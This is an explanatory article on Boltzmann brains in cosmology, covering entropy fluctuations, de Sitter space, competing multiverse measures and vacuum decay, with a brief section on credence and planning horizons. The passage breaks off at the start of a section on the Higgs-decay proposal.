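# Boltzmann brains, cosmological measures and an agent's planning horizon

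## What is a Boltzmann brain, and why does physics predict them?

A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms when particles fall into the right arrangement by chance, with memories of things that never happened. Nobody has observed one, but physicists discuss them because several otherwise credible theories of the universe, including a straightforward reading of the current standard one, seem to predict that they will vastly outnumber the brains that evolved on planets. *Realism about the external world* (2026) summarizes the usual statement of the problem: if most observers are Boltzmann brains, then any given observer probably is one, so that observer's memories, and the physics that led to this conclusion, are probably false.

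A lone brain is only the smallest case. Random fluctuations could also produce a person in a furnished room, a planet, or a whole galaxy with astronomers in it. Observers that form this way, at any scale, are fluctuation observers. Some physicists use "Boltzmann brain" for all of them, as *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) does. An ordinary observer is one who arose by evolution after a Big Bang that started out very orderly.

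Cosmologists test their theories by the ratio of fluctuation observers to ordinary ones. Philosophers ask what someone should believe on learning that fluctuation observers outnumber ordinary ones. Decision theorists ask whether someone who will probably dissolve within a second has any reason to plan for the future.

### Entropy and chance

A microstate of a box of gas is a complete list of where every molecule is and how it is moving. A macrostate describes only what a thermometer and a pressure gauge could measure, so a huge number of microstates fit any one macrostate. Boltzmann's formula S = k log W defines the entropy S in terms of the logarithm of that number, W. The constant k only fixes the units, and physicists often set it to 1.

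If the molecules wander through all the microstates without favouring any, the gas spends time in each macrostate in proportion to W, which is exp(S). So the probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is proportional to exp(−ΔS). With 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half of the box is one in 2^100, or about 10^−30. This matches exp(−ΔS), because the entropy drop is 100 × ln 2, or about 69. A litre of air has more than 10^22 molecules, so the exponent has 23 digits and nobody will ever see all the air gather in one half. But the probability is not zero, so in a box that lasts forever it happens sooner or later.

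### From a galaxy down to a brain

Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded mechanical system, left alone, eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting state. Ernst Zermelo argued against Ludwig Boltzmann that entropy therefore cannot rise forever. Carroll (2017) points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that Boltzmann's several replies were not all consistent with one another. One reply, which is close to what physicists believe now, was that the universe, or at least our part of it, started in a very improbable state.

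Boltzmann also suggested a bolder idea, which he credited to his assistant, Schuetz. Perhaps the universe is infinitely old and, as a whole, in featureless equilibrium, but galaxy-sized regions here and there fluctuate into order for a while. Observers would live only in these ordered regions, which is why they would see order around them.

The idea that our world is a chance fluctuation fails for a reason Arthur Eddington gave in 1931. Observers need some order around them, but much less than a galaxy's worth, and every unnecessary piece of order makes a fluctuation exponentially rarer. If our world were a fluctuation, physicists should therefore find themselves surrounded by as much disorder as their existence allows. Richard Feynman later made the same point to undergraduates as a prediction, in a passage reproduced in *Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains*, a post on Carroll's blog, Preposterous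 Universe. Someone who finds black and white molecules neatly separated in one part of a box, and thinks chance did it, should expect a mixture everywhere else. But astronomers keep finding order in new parts of the sky, and Feynman concluded that this order is left over from how the universe began.

*The Thermodynamic Arrow* explains that the same reasoning applies to the past. In Boltzmann's bolder picture, today's world is much more likely to have emerged from a more disordered state than from one with even lower entropy. Its fossils and history books would then be accidents.

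*Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time*, by Andreas Albrecht, discussed how smaller fluctuations are more likely than larger ones. In 2004, Albrecht and Sorbo extended this reasoning in *Can the universe afford inflation?* to conclude that the most likely fluctuation that fits everything a person knows is that person's brain, with apparent memories of telescope images, appearing briefly out of chaos and then dissolving back into it. They also calculated an example of how sharply the probability falls as fluctuations get larger. In a box of radiation at room temperature, the contents of one cubic centimetre could squeeze by chance into a cubic millimetre. If the contents of two cubic centimetres did so instead, the event would be rarer by a factor of about exp(5 × 10^8).

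On a planet near a hot star, evolution makes a brain far more easily than chance does. But such a planet is itself a long way from equilibrium, and in a dead universe chance would first have to produce the whole biosphere, which requires a much larger drop in entropy than producing one brain. In the comments on the Preposterous Universe post, George Musser raised the concern that a brain that pictures an ordered universe seems to need as much complexity as the universe it pictures. Carroll answered that how unlikely a fluctuation is depends on the drop in entropy, not on complexity. "Black molecules on the left, white on the right" describes a thimble and a swimming pool equally briefly, but sorting the molecules in the pool requires a far larger drop in entropy.

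### Why empty space resembles a box of gas

For most of the twentieth century, this did not trouble cosmologists. They expected the expanding universe either to collapse, probably long before a Boltzmann brain could form, or to thin out until there was nothing left to make one from. Then in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up.

The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy whose density stays the same as space grows. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, contrasts this with a box of particles, whose density halves when the box doubles in volume. Because dark energy doesn't dilute, the expansion keeps accelerating. Stars burn out, black holes evaporate, and the universe approaches de Sitter space, which is empty and expands forever.

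De Sitter space is empty but not perfectly cold. Light from anything more than roughly 10^10 light-years away never reaches an observer there, because the space in between grows too fast. Every observer is therefore surrounded by a horizon, rather like a black hole's horizon turned inside out. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black-hole horizons give off faint heat radiation, and soon afterwards Gibbons and Hawking showed that the de Sitter horizon behaves similarly. A detector in the empty space would register particles at a temperature T = 1/(2πR), where R is the radius of the horizon, in units where the constants of nature equal 1. Carroll puts this temperature at about 10^−33 electronvolts for our universe, or roughly 10^−29 of a degree above absolute zero.

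That tiny number brings Boltzmann's picture back. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind argued in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002) that the region inside the horizon, with its fixed temperature and finite entropy, behaves like a sealed box of gas, and that after a time of order exp(10^120) it will return to the kind of state from which our universe began. They also considered a world like ours in which the microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, is at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7. No normal history leads to such a world, because so much early heat would have broken up the atomic nuclei. Yet fluctuations would produce many more such worlds than worlds like ours, because more microstates fit the description. The three physicists suspected that the cosmological constant is not truly constant. The usual counting also depends on empty de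 Sitter space fluctuating, which is disputed. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argue in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) that, under certain plausible assumptions, such space does not fluctuate.

### Two universes

Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each about the size of our observable universe. Universe A lasts about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our own. Universe B lasts about exp(10^122) seconds, the time a system with the entropy of our de Sitter horizon would take to return to its starting state. Both begin with the same orderly Big Bang, so they contain the same number of ordinary observers. That number is at least 10^11 or so, the number of people who have lived on Earth. Carroll's upper limit is 10^124, which assumes 10^100 observers around each of 10^24 stars to allow for vast numbers of simulated people.

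The thin gas in de Sitter space consists of particles with an energy of about T each, and its entropy is roughly the number of particles. A brain of mass M uses up M/T of them, so it lowers the entropy by ΔS = M/T. Carroll assumes a very modest brain of about a gram, with 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons that each have a mass of about 10^9 electronvolts. Dividing the total mass by T, which is about 10^−33 electronvolts, gives a ΔS of about 10^66. Brains therefore appear at a rate of about exp(−10^66).

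Universe A contains about 10^96 units of space and time in which a brain could form. Multiplying the rate of exp(−10^66) by 10^96 barely changes it, so the expected number of brains is effectively zero. In universe B the multiplier is exp(10^122), so the expected number is exp(10^122 − 10^66). Subtracting 10^66 reduces the exponent by only one part in 10^56, so the number of brains is still enormous.

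| | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10^18 | exp(10^122) |
| Ordinary observers | 10^11 to 10^124 | 10^11 to 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | exp(−10^66), in effect none | exp(10^122) |

The size of these numbers makes the result robust. The most generous count of ordinary observers is only about exp(286). The result also holds under different definitions of a brain. Using the mass of a real human brain, about 1.4 kilograms, increases 10^66 to 10^69 but doesn't change the table's conclusion. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) considers a less demanding case, any device that could hold as much information as a human brain, in the most favorable kind of space. The largest rate it discusses is about exp(−10^16), which is still far too low to matter in a universe as short-lived as A.

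The share of observers who are Boltzmann brains nearly always comes out very close to 0 or very close to 1, depending on whether brains can fluctuate into existence at all and whether the universe lasts long enough for them to do so. In *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, where the universe contracts and expands again, requiring ordinary observers to outnumber the brains sets a condition on the length of the cycle.

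### Larger and longer-lasting fluctuations

A reader with arms, a desk and a view of the street is plainly not a bare brain adrift in space, but could still be part of a larger fluctuation that includes the body and its surroundings. Carroll's formula, ΔS = M/T, roughly estimates the drop in entropy that these larger fluctuations require, though gravity makes it less reliable for the biggest objects.

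| What forms | Rough mass | ΔS |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll's minimal brain | 1 gram | 10^66 |
| A human brain | 1.4 kilograms | 10^69 |
| A person in a furnished room | 1 tonne | 10^72 |
| A planet like Earth | 6 × 10^24 kilograms | 10^94 |
| A solar system | 2 × 10^30 kilograms | 10^99 |
| A large galaxy | 10^12 Suns | 10^111 |

Every step down the table is ruinous for the odds. For each person in a room there are something like exp(10^72) bare brains. And yet all the figures in the last column are tiny beside 10^122, so universe B has time for about exp(10^122) of each item, galaxies included. People in fluctuated rooms are a vanishing minority of fluctuation observers, and they still swamp the ordinary ones. (*Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* has lower prices, 10^51 for a working human-like brain and 10^85 for a solar system, because it assumes smaller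 horizons than ours and therefore warmer space.)

A brain that lasts longer also requires a larger drop in entropy. A minimal brain needs to survive only about a second, enough to register one observation. To survive for an hour it needs warmth and oxygen, and to survive for a lifetime it needs something like a sun. In our universe, each extra gram of matter makes the fluctuation rarer by another factor of about exp(10^66). So among fluctuation observers having the same experience right now, those about to dissolve vastly outnumber those with a future. Requiring a real past makes a fluctuation rarer in the same way. In Carroll's example, a photograph of a birthday party that forms by chance almost always forms without the party ever having happened.

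### Credence and choice

An agent's credence in a claim is its degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. A prior is its credence before it takes a piece of evidence into account. The likelihood of a theory is the probability of that evidence if the theory is true. Under Bayes's theorem, the new credence is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Someone who starts with a prior of one half for each of universes A and B, and then sees something a thousand times less probable in B than in A, should end with a credence in B of about one in a thousand. How probable our own evidence is in universe B depends on contested rules for reasoning about which observer one is.

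Expected utility is the standard guide to choice. The agent scores each act by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability given that act and adding up the results, then picks the act with the highest total. The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent lets consequences affect its choice. A pension worth 100 units in thirty years counts for 90 to someone who is 90 per cent sure of living to draw it, and for practically nothing to someone convinced they are a Boltzmann brain with one second left to exist.

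## How does the choice of measure decide which observers dominate?

Universes A and B were easy to compare because each contained a finite number of observers. Many models of the early universe predict infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. Infinity divided by infinity has no definite value, so nobody can say which kind is more common without first choosing a way to count.

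### Inflation that never stops

Most cosmologists think that a burst of extremely fast expansion, called inflation, came before the hot Big Bang. The energy of space itself drove this expansion, because space was in a high-energy state called a false vacuum. A false vacuum is unstable, so bubbles of lower-energy space form in it here and there by quantum tunnelling and expand. Stars and observers can then develop inside these bubbles, which cosmologists call pocket universes. In this picture, we live in one of them.

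The false vacuum between the bubbles keeps expanding too. If it expands faster than it decays, its volume keeps growing and new bubbles form forever. Freivogel (2011) argues in *Making predictions in the multiverse* that this "eternal inflation" is hard to avoid. It needs only one false vacuum that decays more slowly than it expands, and a starting patch that contains some of it. Vacua decay by tunnelling, which is exponentially slow, and string theory seems to allow a huge number of them (physicists often put it at 10^500), so it would be surprising if none qualified.

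Eternal inflation could also explain why the cosmological constant is about 10^120 times smaller than physicists would naively expect. Janssen explains that if the constant takes different values in different pocket universes, in nearly all of them it is too large for galaxies to form, and observers can exist only in the rare pockets where it is small. Steven Weinberg's calculation based on this reasoning predicts a value close to the measured one. Physicists who want to keep this explanation have to deal with the infinities that eternal inflation produces.

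The natural way to make predictions in such a cosmos is to count observations. Freivogel writes the relative probability of two observations A and B as N_A/N_B, where N_A and N_B are the number of times each occurs, assuming that we are equally likely to be anywhere that fits our data. But there are infinitely many pocket universes, each infinitely large inside, so both numbers are infinite.

The ratio of two infinite counts depends on the order of counting. Among the whole numbers up to any large limit, about half are even. If the same numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ..., with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of the numbers in any long opening stretch are even. Most people would call the first order natural, but spacetime has no such obvious order, because relativity allows many ways of slicing it into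 successive moments.

A cosmological measure is a rule for assigning relative probabilities to observations. It usually relies on a cutoff, which means counting the events of each kind on one side of a boundary in spacetime and taking the limit of their ratio as the boundary moves off to infinity. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, stress that the choice of measure matters. Two measures often give exponentially different odds for the same pair of observations, so a cosmological theory is incomplete until it includes a measure.

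### A toy model

This illustrative model uses made-up numbers, but the real proposals work in much the same way. Time passes in steps. One region forms at step 0, and every later step creates g times as many new regions as the step before. Each region contains 1,000 ordinary observers when it forms. From the next step on, it also produces f fluctuation observers per unit of volume per step, forever. Its volume starts at 1 and grows by a factor of v each step.

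With g = 2, v = 1 and f = 1, a single region has 1,000 ordinary observers and gains one fluctuation observer per step. The two kinds are equal in number after 1,000 steps. After a million steps, fluctuation observers outnumber ordinary ones by a thousand to one, and the ratio keeps growing without limit. Every region has the same history, so counting region by region over each region's whole future gives infinitely many fluctuation observers for every ordinary one.

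Now count across all regions up to a common time instead, and let that time get later and later.

| Last step counted | Regions | Ordinary observers | Fluctuation observers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 15 | 15,000 | 11 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 2,047,000 | 2,036 | 0.00099 |

The ratio settles at 0.001. At any time, about half of all regions are new, a quarter are one step old, an eighth are two steps old, and so on, so the old regions, which contain many fluctuation observers, are always a tiny minority. Both methods eventually count every observer in the same set of regions.

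For other values of g and v, a region of age a produces f × v^(a−1) fluctuation observers in its latest step, and regions of that age are g^a times rarer than newborn ones. Summing f × v^(a−1)/g^a over all ages gives f/(g − v), so the ratio of fluctuation observers to ordinary ones is f/(1000(g − v)).

This only works if g is greater than v. If each region's volume grows as fast as the number of regions, or faster, the sum diverges and the fluctuation observers eventually outnumber the ordinary ones, even with a common time. With g = 2 and v = 3, for example, this happens at step 18, and the ratio of fluctuation observers to ordinary ones then grows by about half with every step.

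### The proper-time cutoff and the youngness problem

Proper time is the time a clock measures as it travels. The proper-time cutoff is defined using a patch of false vacuum full of imaginary clocks that all start at zero and drift apart as space expands. We count the events of each kind that happen before the local clock reads t, take the ratios between these counts, and find their limit as t goes to infinity.

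This seems to solve the problem of Boltzmann brains. In proper time, the fastest-expanding vacuum in the multiverse sets g, and the much slower expansion of our own kind of space sets v, so the gap between them is huge. *Return of the Boltzmann Brains* (Page 2006) describes a solution of this kind by Andrei Linde. It works as long as the gap is much larger than the rate at which Boltzmann brains form, which Page had put at around exp(−10^42).

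The gap is so large that it creates a new problem. Bousso and colleagues compare pocket universes that are 13.7 billion years old, like ours, with ones that are 13 billion years old. The younger ones could form up to 700 million years later, and the false vacuum kept growing during that time. The fastest vacuum plausibly expands by a factor of e in each direction in about one Planck time, or 5 × 10^−44 seconds, and 700 million years is about 4 × 10^59 Planck times. Volume grows in three directions, so the exponent is three times that, and there are about exp(10^60) younger pocket universes for every one as old as ours. The younger ones may well have fewer observers each, but surely not by a factor that large.

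This is the youngness problem, and it also arises when inflation is slower. At the rate used in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the number of pocket universes still multiplies by exp(10^37) every second. This would imply that there is almost certainly no civilization in our universe even one second more advanced than ours. The temperature of the microwave background is a better test, because young universes are hot. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) cites a calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark that, under the proper-time cutoff, the probability of measuring less than 3 degrees above absolute zero is 10^(−10^56), yet astronomers measure 2.7 degrees. *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (2011) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the amounts of hot and cool space in pockets of different ages.

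The proper-time cutoff doesn't even get rid of fluctuation observers. It favors young observers so strongly that forming early outweighs the improbability of forming by chance. Bousso and colleagues conclude that the typical observer would be a random fluctuation in the hot, dense early universe, which they call a Boltzmann baby. They tried several modifications of the cutoff and found none that made a background temperature of 2.7 degrees a typical observation.

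### The stationary measure

*Stationary Measure in the Multiverse* (2008) proposed a repair that keeps proper time but gives extra weight to pocket universes that have had longer to develop. If one kind of event takes longer than another by a time Δt, the measure multiplies its count by exp(3HΔt), where H is the fastest expansion rate anywhere. This cancels the advantage that proper time gives to young pocket universes. Because a pocket universe grows as it cools, low background temperatures are then more probable than high ones.

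In *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, De Simone, Guth, Linde and three others agree that the stationary measure can avoid both the youngness problem and the Boltzmann brains. But it has a runaway problem, because it suggests that we should observe extreme values for the strength of gravity and the size of the early density ripples that grew into galaxies. Both values are in fact in the middle of the range that allows life. Freivogel makes the more basic objection that no version of the repair seems both simple and well defined.

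### Counting pocket by pocket

Pocket-based measures do not use a common time. They assign a probability to each kind of pocket universe, then count the observers in a very large volume within one pocket, over all time. This corresponds to counting region by region in the toy model and gives the same result. Bousso and colleagues say that an early proposal of this type predicted, with probability 1, that we are isolated Boltzmann brains in a late, empty universe. Its supporters then refined it, but the refinement seems contrived. Pocket-based counting also has the same runaway problem as the stationary measure.

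In "Return of the Boltzmann Brains", Page shows why this approach deserves to be taken seriously. He imagines humans who are young for 100 years, when their observations mostly make sense, and then senile for trillions of years, when they mostly don't. If the population grows fast enough, the young always outnumber the senile, so most observations at any given moment make sense. Linde's solution works the same way. But counting all the observations each person ever makes seems simpler to Page, and by that count nearly all observations are nonsense.

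The equivalent in cosmology is to take one connected region of our kind of space and count the observations in it from its formation until its decay. This also weights by volume, as Linde's rule does. Nearly all the observations then belong to Boltzmann brains, unless such regions decay with a half-life of less than about 20 billion years. Page admits that Linde's rule fits the evidence better, since our observations are orderly. He uses the example to argue that nothing in the physics makes Linde's rule the natural one.

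Bousso and colleagues treat a measure like any other scientific hypothesis. It should be simple, general and well defined, and physicists should reject it if it conflicts with observation. This approach is reasonable, but if physicists choose a measure partly because it makes Boltzmann brains rare, they can't then count that rarity as a successful prediction.

In *Cosmological Measures without Volume Weighting* (2008), Page later suggested replacing volume weighting with the average density of each kind of observation across space, so that a moment in the history of the universe gets no extra weight just because space is larger by then. This helps with any single moment, but we must still add up the moments, and a universe that lasts forever has infinitely many late ones that contain nothing but Boltzmann brains. All the methods Page had found for adding them up seemed rather ad hoc to him.

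### The scale-factor cutoff

The scale-factor cutoff works like the proper-time cutoff, but it measures time by how much space has expanded instead of by clocks. One unit of scale-factor time is the time it takes space to expand by a factor of e in each direction. The cutoff can be pictured using fine dust spread evenly through the starting patch. The dust thins out as space expands, and the count stops wherever its density falls below a chosen level, which is then taken to zero.

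The fastest-expanding vacuum now has no great advantage, because it grows by the same factor in each unit of time as other kinds of space do, even though it completes each unit sooner. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* calculates that the bias towards youth then operates over billions of years instead of about 10^−38 seconds, and would be too weak to detect.

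But the gap between g and v, which limited the fluctuation observers, also nearly disappears. Every kind of space grows by a factor of e^3, or about 20, per unit of time, before losses to vacuum decay. Suppose our kind of space loses a small fraction κ per unit. The multiverse as a whole loses a much smaller fraction q, which depends mainly on the vacuum that decays most slowly. In the toy model, this means that g = e^(3−q) and v = e^(3−κ). If q is negligible, then g − v is about 20κ, and the ratio of fluctuation observers to ordinary ones is f/(20,000κ). A factor of 20,000 is negligible next to rates like exp(−10^66), so the result depends on f/κ, the rate at which space produces fluctuation observers divided by the rate at which it decays.

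De Simone and colleagues reach the same result without the toy model's simplifications. They ignore any factor between exp(−10^14) and exp(10^14), a range that includes even the estimated number of vacua in string theory. They start with a chain of three vacua, in which a false vacuum decays into our kind of space, which then decays into a vacuum that makes no further transitions. If our kind of space decays more slowly than its parent, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers grows without limit, as it does for the fluctuation observers in the toy model when v is greater than g. The problem is less severe if there is also a very long-lived vacuum that occasionally jumps up in energy and so keeps replenishing the parent.

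De Simone and colleagues' main condition is that every vacuum must decay faster than it produces Boltzmann brains. The long-lived vacuum that replenishes the others must meet a stricter condition. It fills almost all of the multiverse, and ordinary observers exist only because of its extremely rare jumps to a higher energy, so any Boltzmann brains it produces must be even rarer than those jumps. That is close to impossible if it can produce brains at all, because the jumps are about as rare as a system returning to its starting state by chance. In practice, this vacuum must therefore be unable to produce them. The group thinks this is quite likely, because the vacuum probably has very little energy and a nearly exact supersymmetry (a symmetry between particles of matter and particles that carry forces), which would probably prevent complex structures from forming.

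### Do vacua decay fast enough?

It is harder to say whether every vacuum meets the main condition. De Simone and colleagues give the following estimates, each depending on a particular model.

| Process | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Formation of a brain built like ours, in the most favourable space | exp(−10^51) |
| Formation of a computer made of massless gas | at most exp(−10^21) |
| Formation of a computer at the theoretical limit of information storage | at most exp(−10^16) |
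| Decay of our own vacuum, if supersymmetry is as strongly broken as standard models require | at least exp(−10^60) |
| Decay of vacua in one well-studied version of string theory | at least exp(−10^22) |

Our vacuum seems to decay faster than it forms Boltzmann brains. Even a decay rate of exp(−10^60) is far faster than exp(−10^66), the rate at which Carroll's one-gram brains form. A brain would have to weigh less than about a microgram to form faster than our vacuum decays. Space with much more dark energy than ours is warmer, so brains form more easily there and the two rates are closer. But if the last line of the table applies to all vacua, brains built like ours are still no threat in any of them.

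Stranger thinking machines could outnumber ordinary observers. The decay rate in the last line is slightly too slow to outpace the formation of the computer made of gas, and much too slow for the computer at the theoretical limit. De Simone and colleagues don't know of any realistic physical system that reaches that limit. They also point out that hot gas can't think, so a working version would need extra parts and would probably be rarer. However, the condition must hold in every vacuum, because if just one of the 10^500 vacua produced brains too quickly, they could outweigh all the ordinary observers in the others. Boltzmann brains would also dominate if a completely stable, empty space with no dark energy produced them at any rate at all.

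They concluded that Boltzmann brains do not rule out the scale-factor cutoff, but the situation "remains uncertain". In a review three years later, Freivogel was only slightly more confident. He wrote that, as far as anyone knows, the vacua of string theory meet the condition, but physicists "could find out otherwise any day". The condition therefore looks plausible for anything resembling a human brain, but nobody has shown that it holds in general.

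### The causal diamond

Proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs both count events across the multiverse. Raphael Bousso's 2006 causal diamond measure counts only the events that could receive a signal from a single path through spacetime and send one back to it.

The motivation comes from black holes. Physicists wrongly concluded that black holes destroy information because their calculations treated the inside and outside of a black hole as a single system. Freivogel infers from this that such calculations can be trusted only within a region that one observer could in principle explore. If so, the infinities of eternal inflation may come from treating regions that can never be in contact as a single system.

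Boltzmann brains accumulate in the causal diamond at a steady rate, because the horizon in de Sitter space stays the same size and the diamond doesn't grow. Their expected number is the production rate multiplied by the lifetime of the vacuum, which again equals the production rate divided by the decay rate. A vacuum that lasted as long as universe B would therefore fill the diamond with Boltzmann brains.

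The causal diamond gives a finite answer only if the path is finite, so the measure leaves out paths that go on forever. Another drawback is that the result depends on where the path begins. With a global cutoff, how the multiverse started soon stops affecting the result. De Simone and colleagues therefore find the causal diamond unattractive, while Freivogel suspects that this independence from starting conditions is an illusion created by viewing the multiverse from outside.

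The two approaches are closely related. If the path begins in the most stable vacuum with positive energy, the causal diamond gives the same probabilities as a global cutoff based on how far light from each event can spread. The scale-factor cutoff is nearly equivalent to counting events within a small, fixed volume around such a path. By 2011, Freivogel could narrow the measures that still agreed with observation to these two. The convergence of such different ideas is encouraging, but both measures seem to predict that we should observe a negative cosmological constant, and ours is positive. The scale-factor cutoff's predictions also depend on the details of how matter moves in our galaxy, because dust inside a galaxy stops thinning out and scale-factor time nearly stops there.

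### Could any measure be satisfactory?

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, argues that the search for a coherent measure may be hopeless and sets out two requirements. The first is that your probabilities should stay the same if time passes and you learn nothing new, provided nobody in your position could have died or come into existence in the meantime. The second is that observers who are together and have identical evidence should agree on the chances of anything they can all observe.

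To show that these two requirements conflict, Olum describes a machine that creates three people every hour, forever. The three share an apartment and have a bedroom each. One has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but nobody has looked. Each person's clock reads 12:00 when they appear. They can talk to each other, and they know that exactly one of the three cards is blue. Since they all have the same evidence, each must give their own card a 1/3 chance of being blue.

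Then the bedroom doors close, and the machine rearranges the rooms into two-person apartments. It pairs the two red-card people from hour N with the blue-card people from hours 2N − 1 and 2N. Every hour produces twice as many red cards as blue ones, but because the supply of both never ends, everyone gets exactly one partner with the other color. Some partners won't exist for many hours, so the machine slows time in the rooms of those who have to wait. When each person's clock reads 12:30, the door opens and they meet their partner.

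Everyone knew about this plan from the start. Nobody has learned anything by 12:30, and nobody has died or been duplicated, so by the first requirement each person should still say 1/3. But exactly one person in each pair has a blue card, and both have the same evidence, so by the second requirement each should say 1/2, which means no measure can satisfy both requirements.

Cutoffs at a common time violate the first requirement. Wherever the cutoff falls, the partners of some red-card people don't exist yet. The resulting probability is 1/3 for people whose clocks read 12:00 and 1/2 for people whose clocks read 12:30. Olum notes that the contradiction would disappear if the cutoff were a real end of time, because reaching 12:30 would then give people new information.

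Our universe is not much like this machine, but making the number of people grow exponentially, as the number of pocket universes does, doesn't escape the proof. Pocket-based measures escape it in simple cases because they include either all of a person's life or none of it. However, they do this by counting the whole future of each pocket universe, which is why Boltzmann brains dominate the count. They also rely on every part of a pocket universe being much the same, and collisions between pocket universes make some parts different.

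Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin would give up the first requirement and let probabilities change merely because time has passed. Olum objects with an example. Your house has two doors, one of which you know is locked. Because of the way your multiverse is set up, at noon you are 99 per cent sure that the front door is unlocked, but you know that from ten seconds past noon you will be 99 per cent sure that the back door is. A tiger appears at one second past noon, when you are ten seconds away from either door. If you run to the front door, you will be almost certain when you arrive that it is locked, but if you run to the back door, you are running towards a door that you now believe is locked. It is hard to see how anyone could act on such shifting probabilities, though someone who only wants to predict the microwave background could perhaps accept them.

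Olum mentions another possible solution, which resembles the reasoning behind the causal diamond. Perhaps it makes no sense to describe widely separated observers as all existing together, in which case you don't need to ask which of them you are. Physicists would still need a procedure for calculating probabilities.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports that no consensus has emerged on a natural measure. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) agrees that the measure problem is not fully solved, but adds that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. That may be true of its own model, in which every region ends up in the same vacuum, but it is clearly not true of Boltzmann brains. Cosmologists often say that inflation needs no special explanation, because even very rare inflating regions soon take over most of the volume. The same paper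 usefully points out that anyone who makes this argument can't refuse to weight by volume when the results are unwelcome.

The simplest argument for Boltzmann brains is that far more of the possible states of the universe contain isolated brains than contain brains in bodies on planets. This argument gives each state a weight that is fixed for all time. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that two states that differ only in overall scale are physically the same, which would make fixed weights wrong. With weights that take gravity into account, brains should be much more likely to appear in star systems than as fluctuations in a smooth early universe. This weakens arguments that only count possible states, but it does less against the argument from universe B, which multiplies the rate at which Boltzmann brains form by an enormous stretch of time.

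Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, use the quantum state of a closed universe to calculate probabilities instead of counting events. They condition the state on what the observer already knows, then use quantum mechanics to work out the probabilities of the next observation. The calculation doesn't depend on the total volume of spacetime, so there is no youngness problem.

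Boltzmann brains are still a threat in this framework, because an empty universe with our vacuum is about exp(10^120) times more likely to appear than one that goes through inflation and a Big Bang. Even if brains formed in the empty universe only at Carroll's rate of exp(−10^66), they would vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Nomura and Ugajin therefore have to assume that empty de Sitter space never produces Boltzmann brains. They suggest that its heat may be real only for something that interacts with it, such as a detector, and may be unable to assemble anything by itself. Whether they are right depends on how quantum gravity works, not on the choice of measure.

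## Can physics rule them out whatever the measure?

Cosmologists need a measure only because they have infinite numbers to compare. If space like ours always ended soon enough, or never produced a brain, ordinary observers would outnumber Boltzmann brains in our pocket universe however they were counted. Physicists have proposed several ways this could happen, but each depends on something nobody has yet established.

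### Vacuum decay that finishes

Vacuum decay is the most direct way to turn a universe like B into one like A, but it works only if the bubbles of new vacuum fill all of space. Although the bubble walls expand at nearly the speed of light, the old vacuum between the bubbles can grow faster than they replace it, as in eternal inflation.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the bubbles have to form. Once dark energy dominates, distances grow by a factor of e in one Hubble time, which is somewhat more than 10 billion years, so volumes grow by e^3, or about 20. Each bubble eventually takes over a sphere that was about as large as the horizon when the bubble formed. If n bubbles form on average in every such sphere per Hubble time, a fraction e^−n of the old vacuum survives, and its total volume changes by a factor of e^(3−n). With one bubble per sphere, nearly two-thirds of the old vacuum disappears,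 but the rest expands to about seven times the original total volume. With four, the total volume shrinks every Hubble time, and the old vacuum eventually disappears.

The break-even point is three bubbles per sphere. This matches Carroll's rule of thumb of roughly one bubble per Hubble volume per Hubble time, because Carroll's Hubble volume is a cube with sides one horizon radius long, and about four of these fit in the sphere. Above the break-even rate, any finite piece of today's universe has a finite future and, like universe A, produces effectively no brains. Below it, the old vacuum grows forever, and the answer again depends on the measure.

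Page's figure of about 20 billion years comes from the same condition. As Gott (2008) explains in *Boltzmann Brains*, a vacuum likely to last longer than this decays too slowly to ever finish decaying. The bubbles must also not produce Boltzmann brains. Page imagined bubbles with nothing inside, not even space. Bubbles of ordinary space would need zero or negative vacuum energy, because any that kept some dark energy would be new de Sitter spaces.

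Even if the universe has a good chance of ending within 20 billion years, Carroll puts the chance of a bubble reaching Earth in any given century at about 10^−8, because a century is about a hundred-millionth of a Hubble time. That risk is too small to affect retirement planning. It is harder to accept the coincidence that the vacuum would last about as long as the universe has already existed. Tunnelling is exponentially slow in most models, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to match. If the vacuum decayed much faster, we wouldn't be here, and if it decayed much more slowly, the decay would never finish.

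### The Higgs proposal

In 2013 Kimberly Boddy and Carroll suggested that known physics might make our vacuum decay at the right speed. The Higgs field, which gives many elementary particles their mass, has a nonzero value even in empty space. If a much larger value has less energy, our vacuum could tunnel to it.

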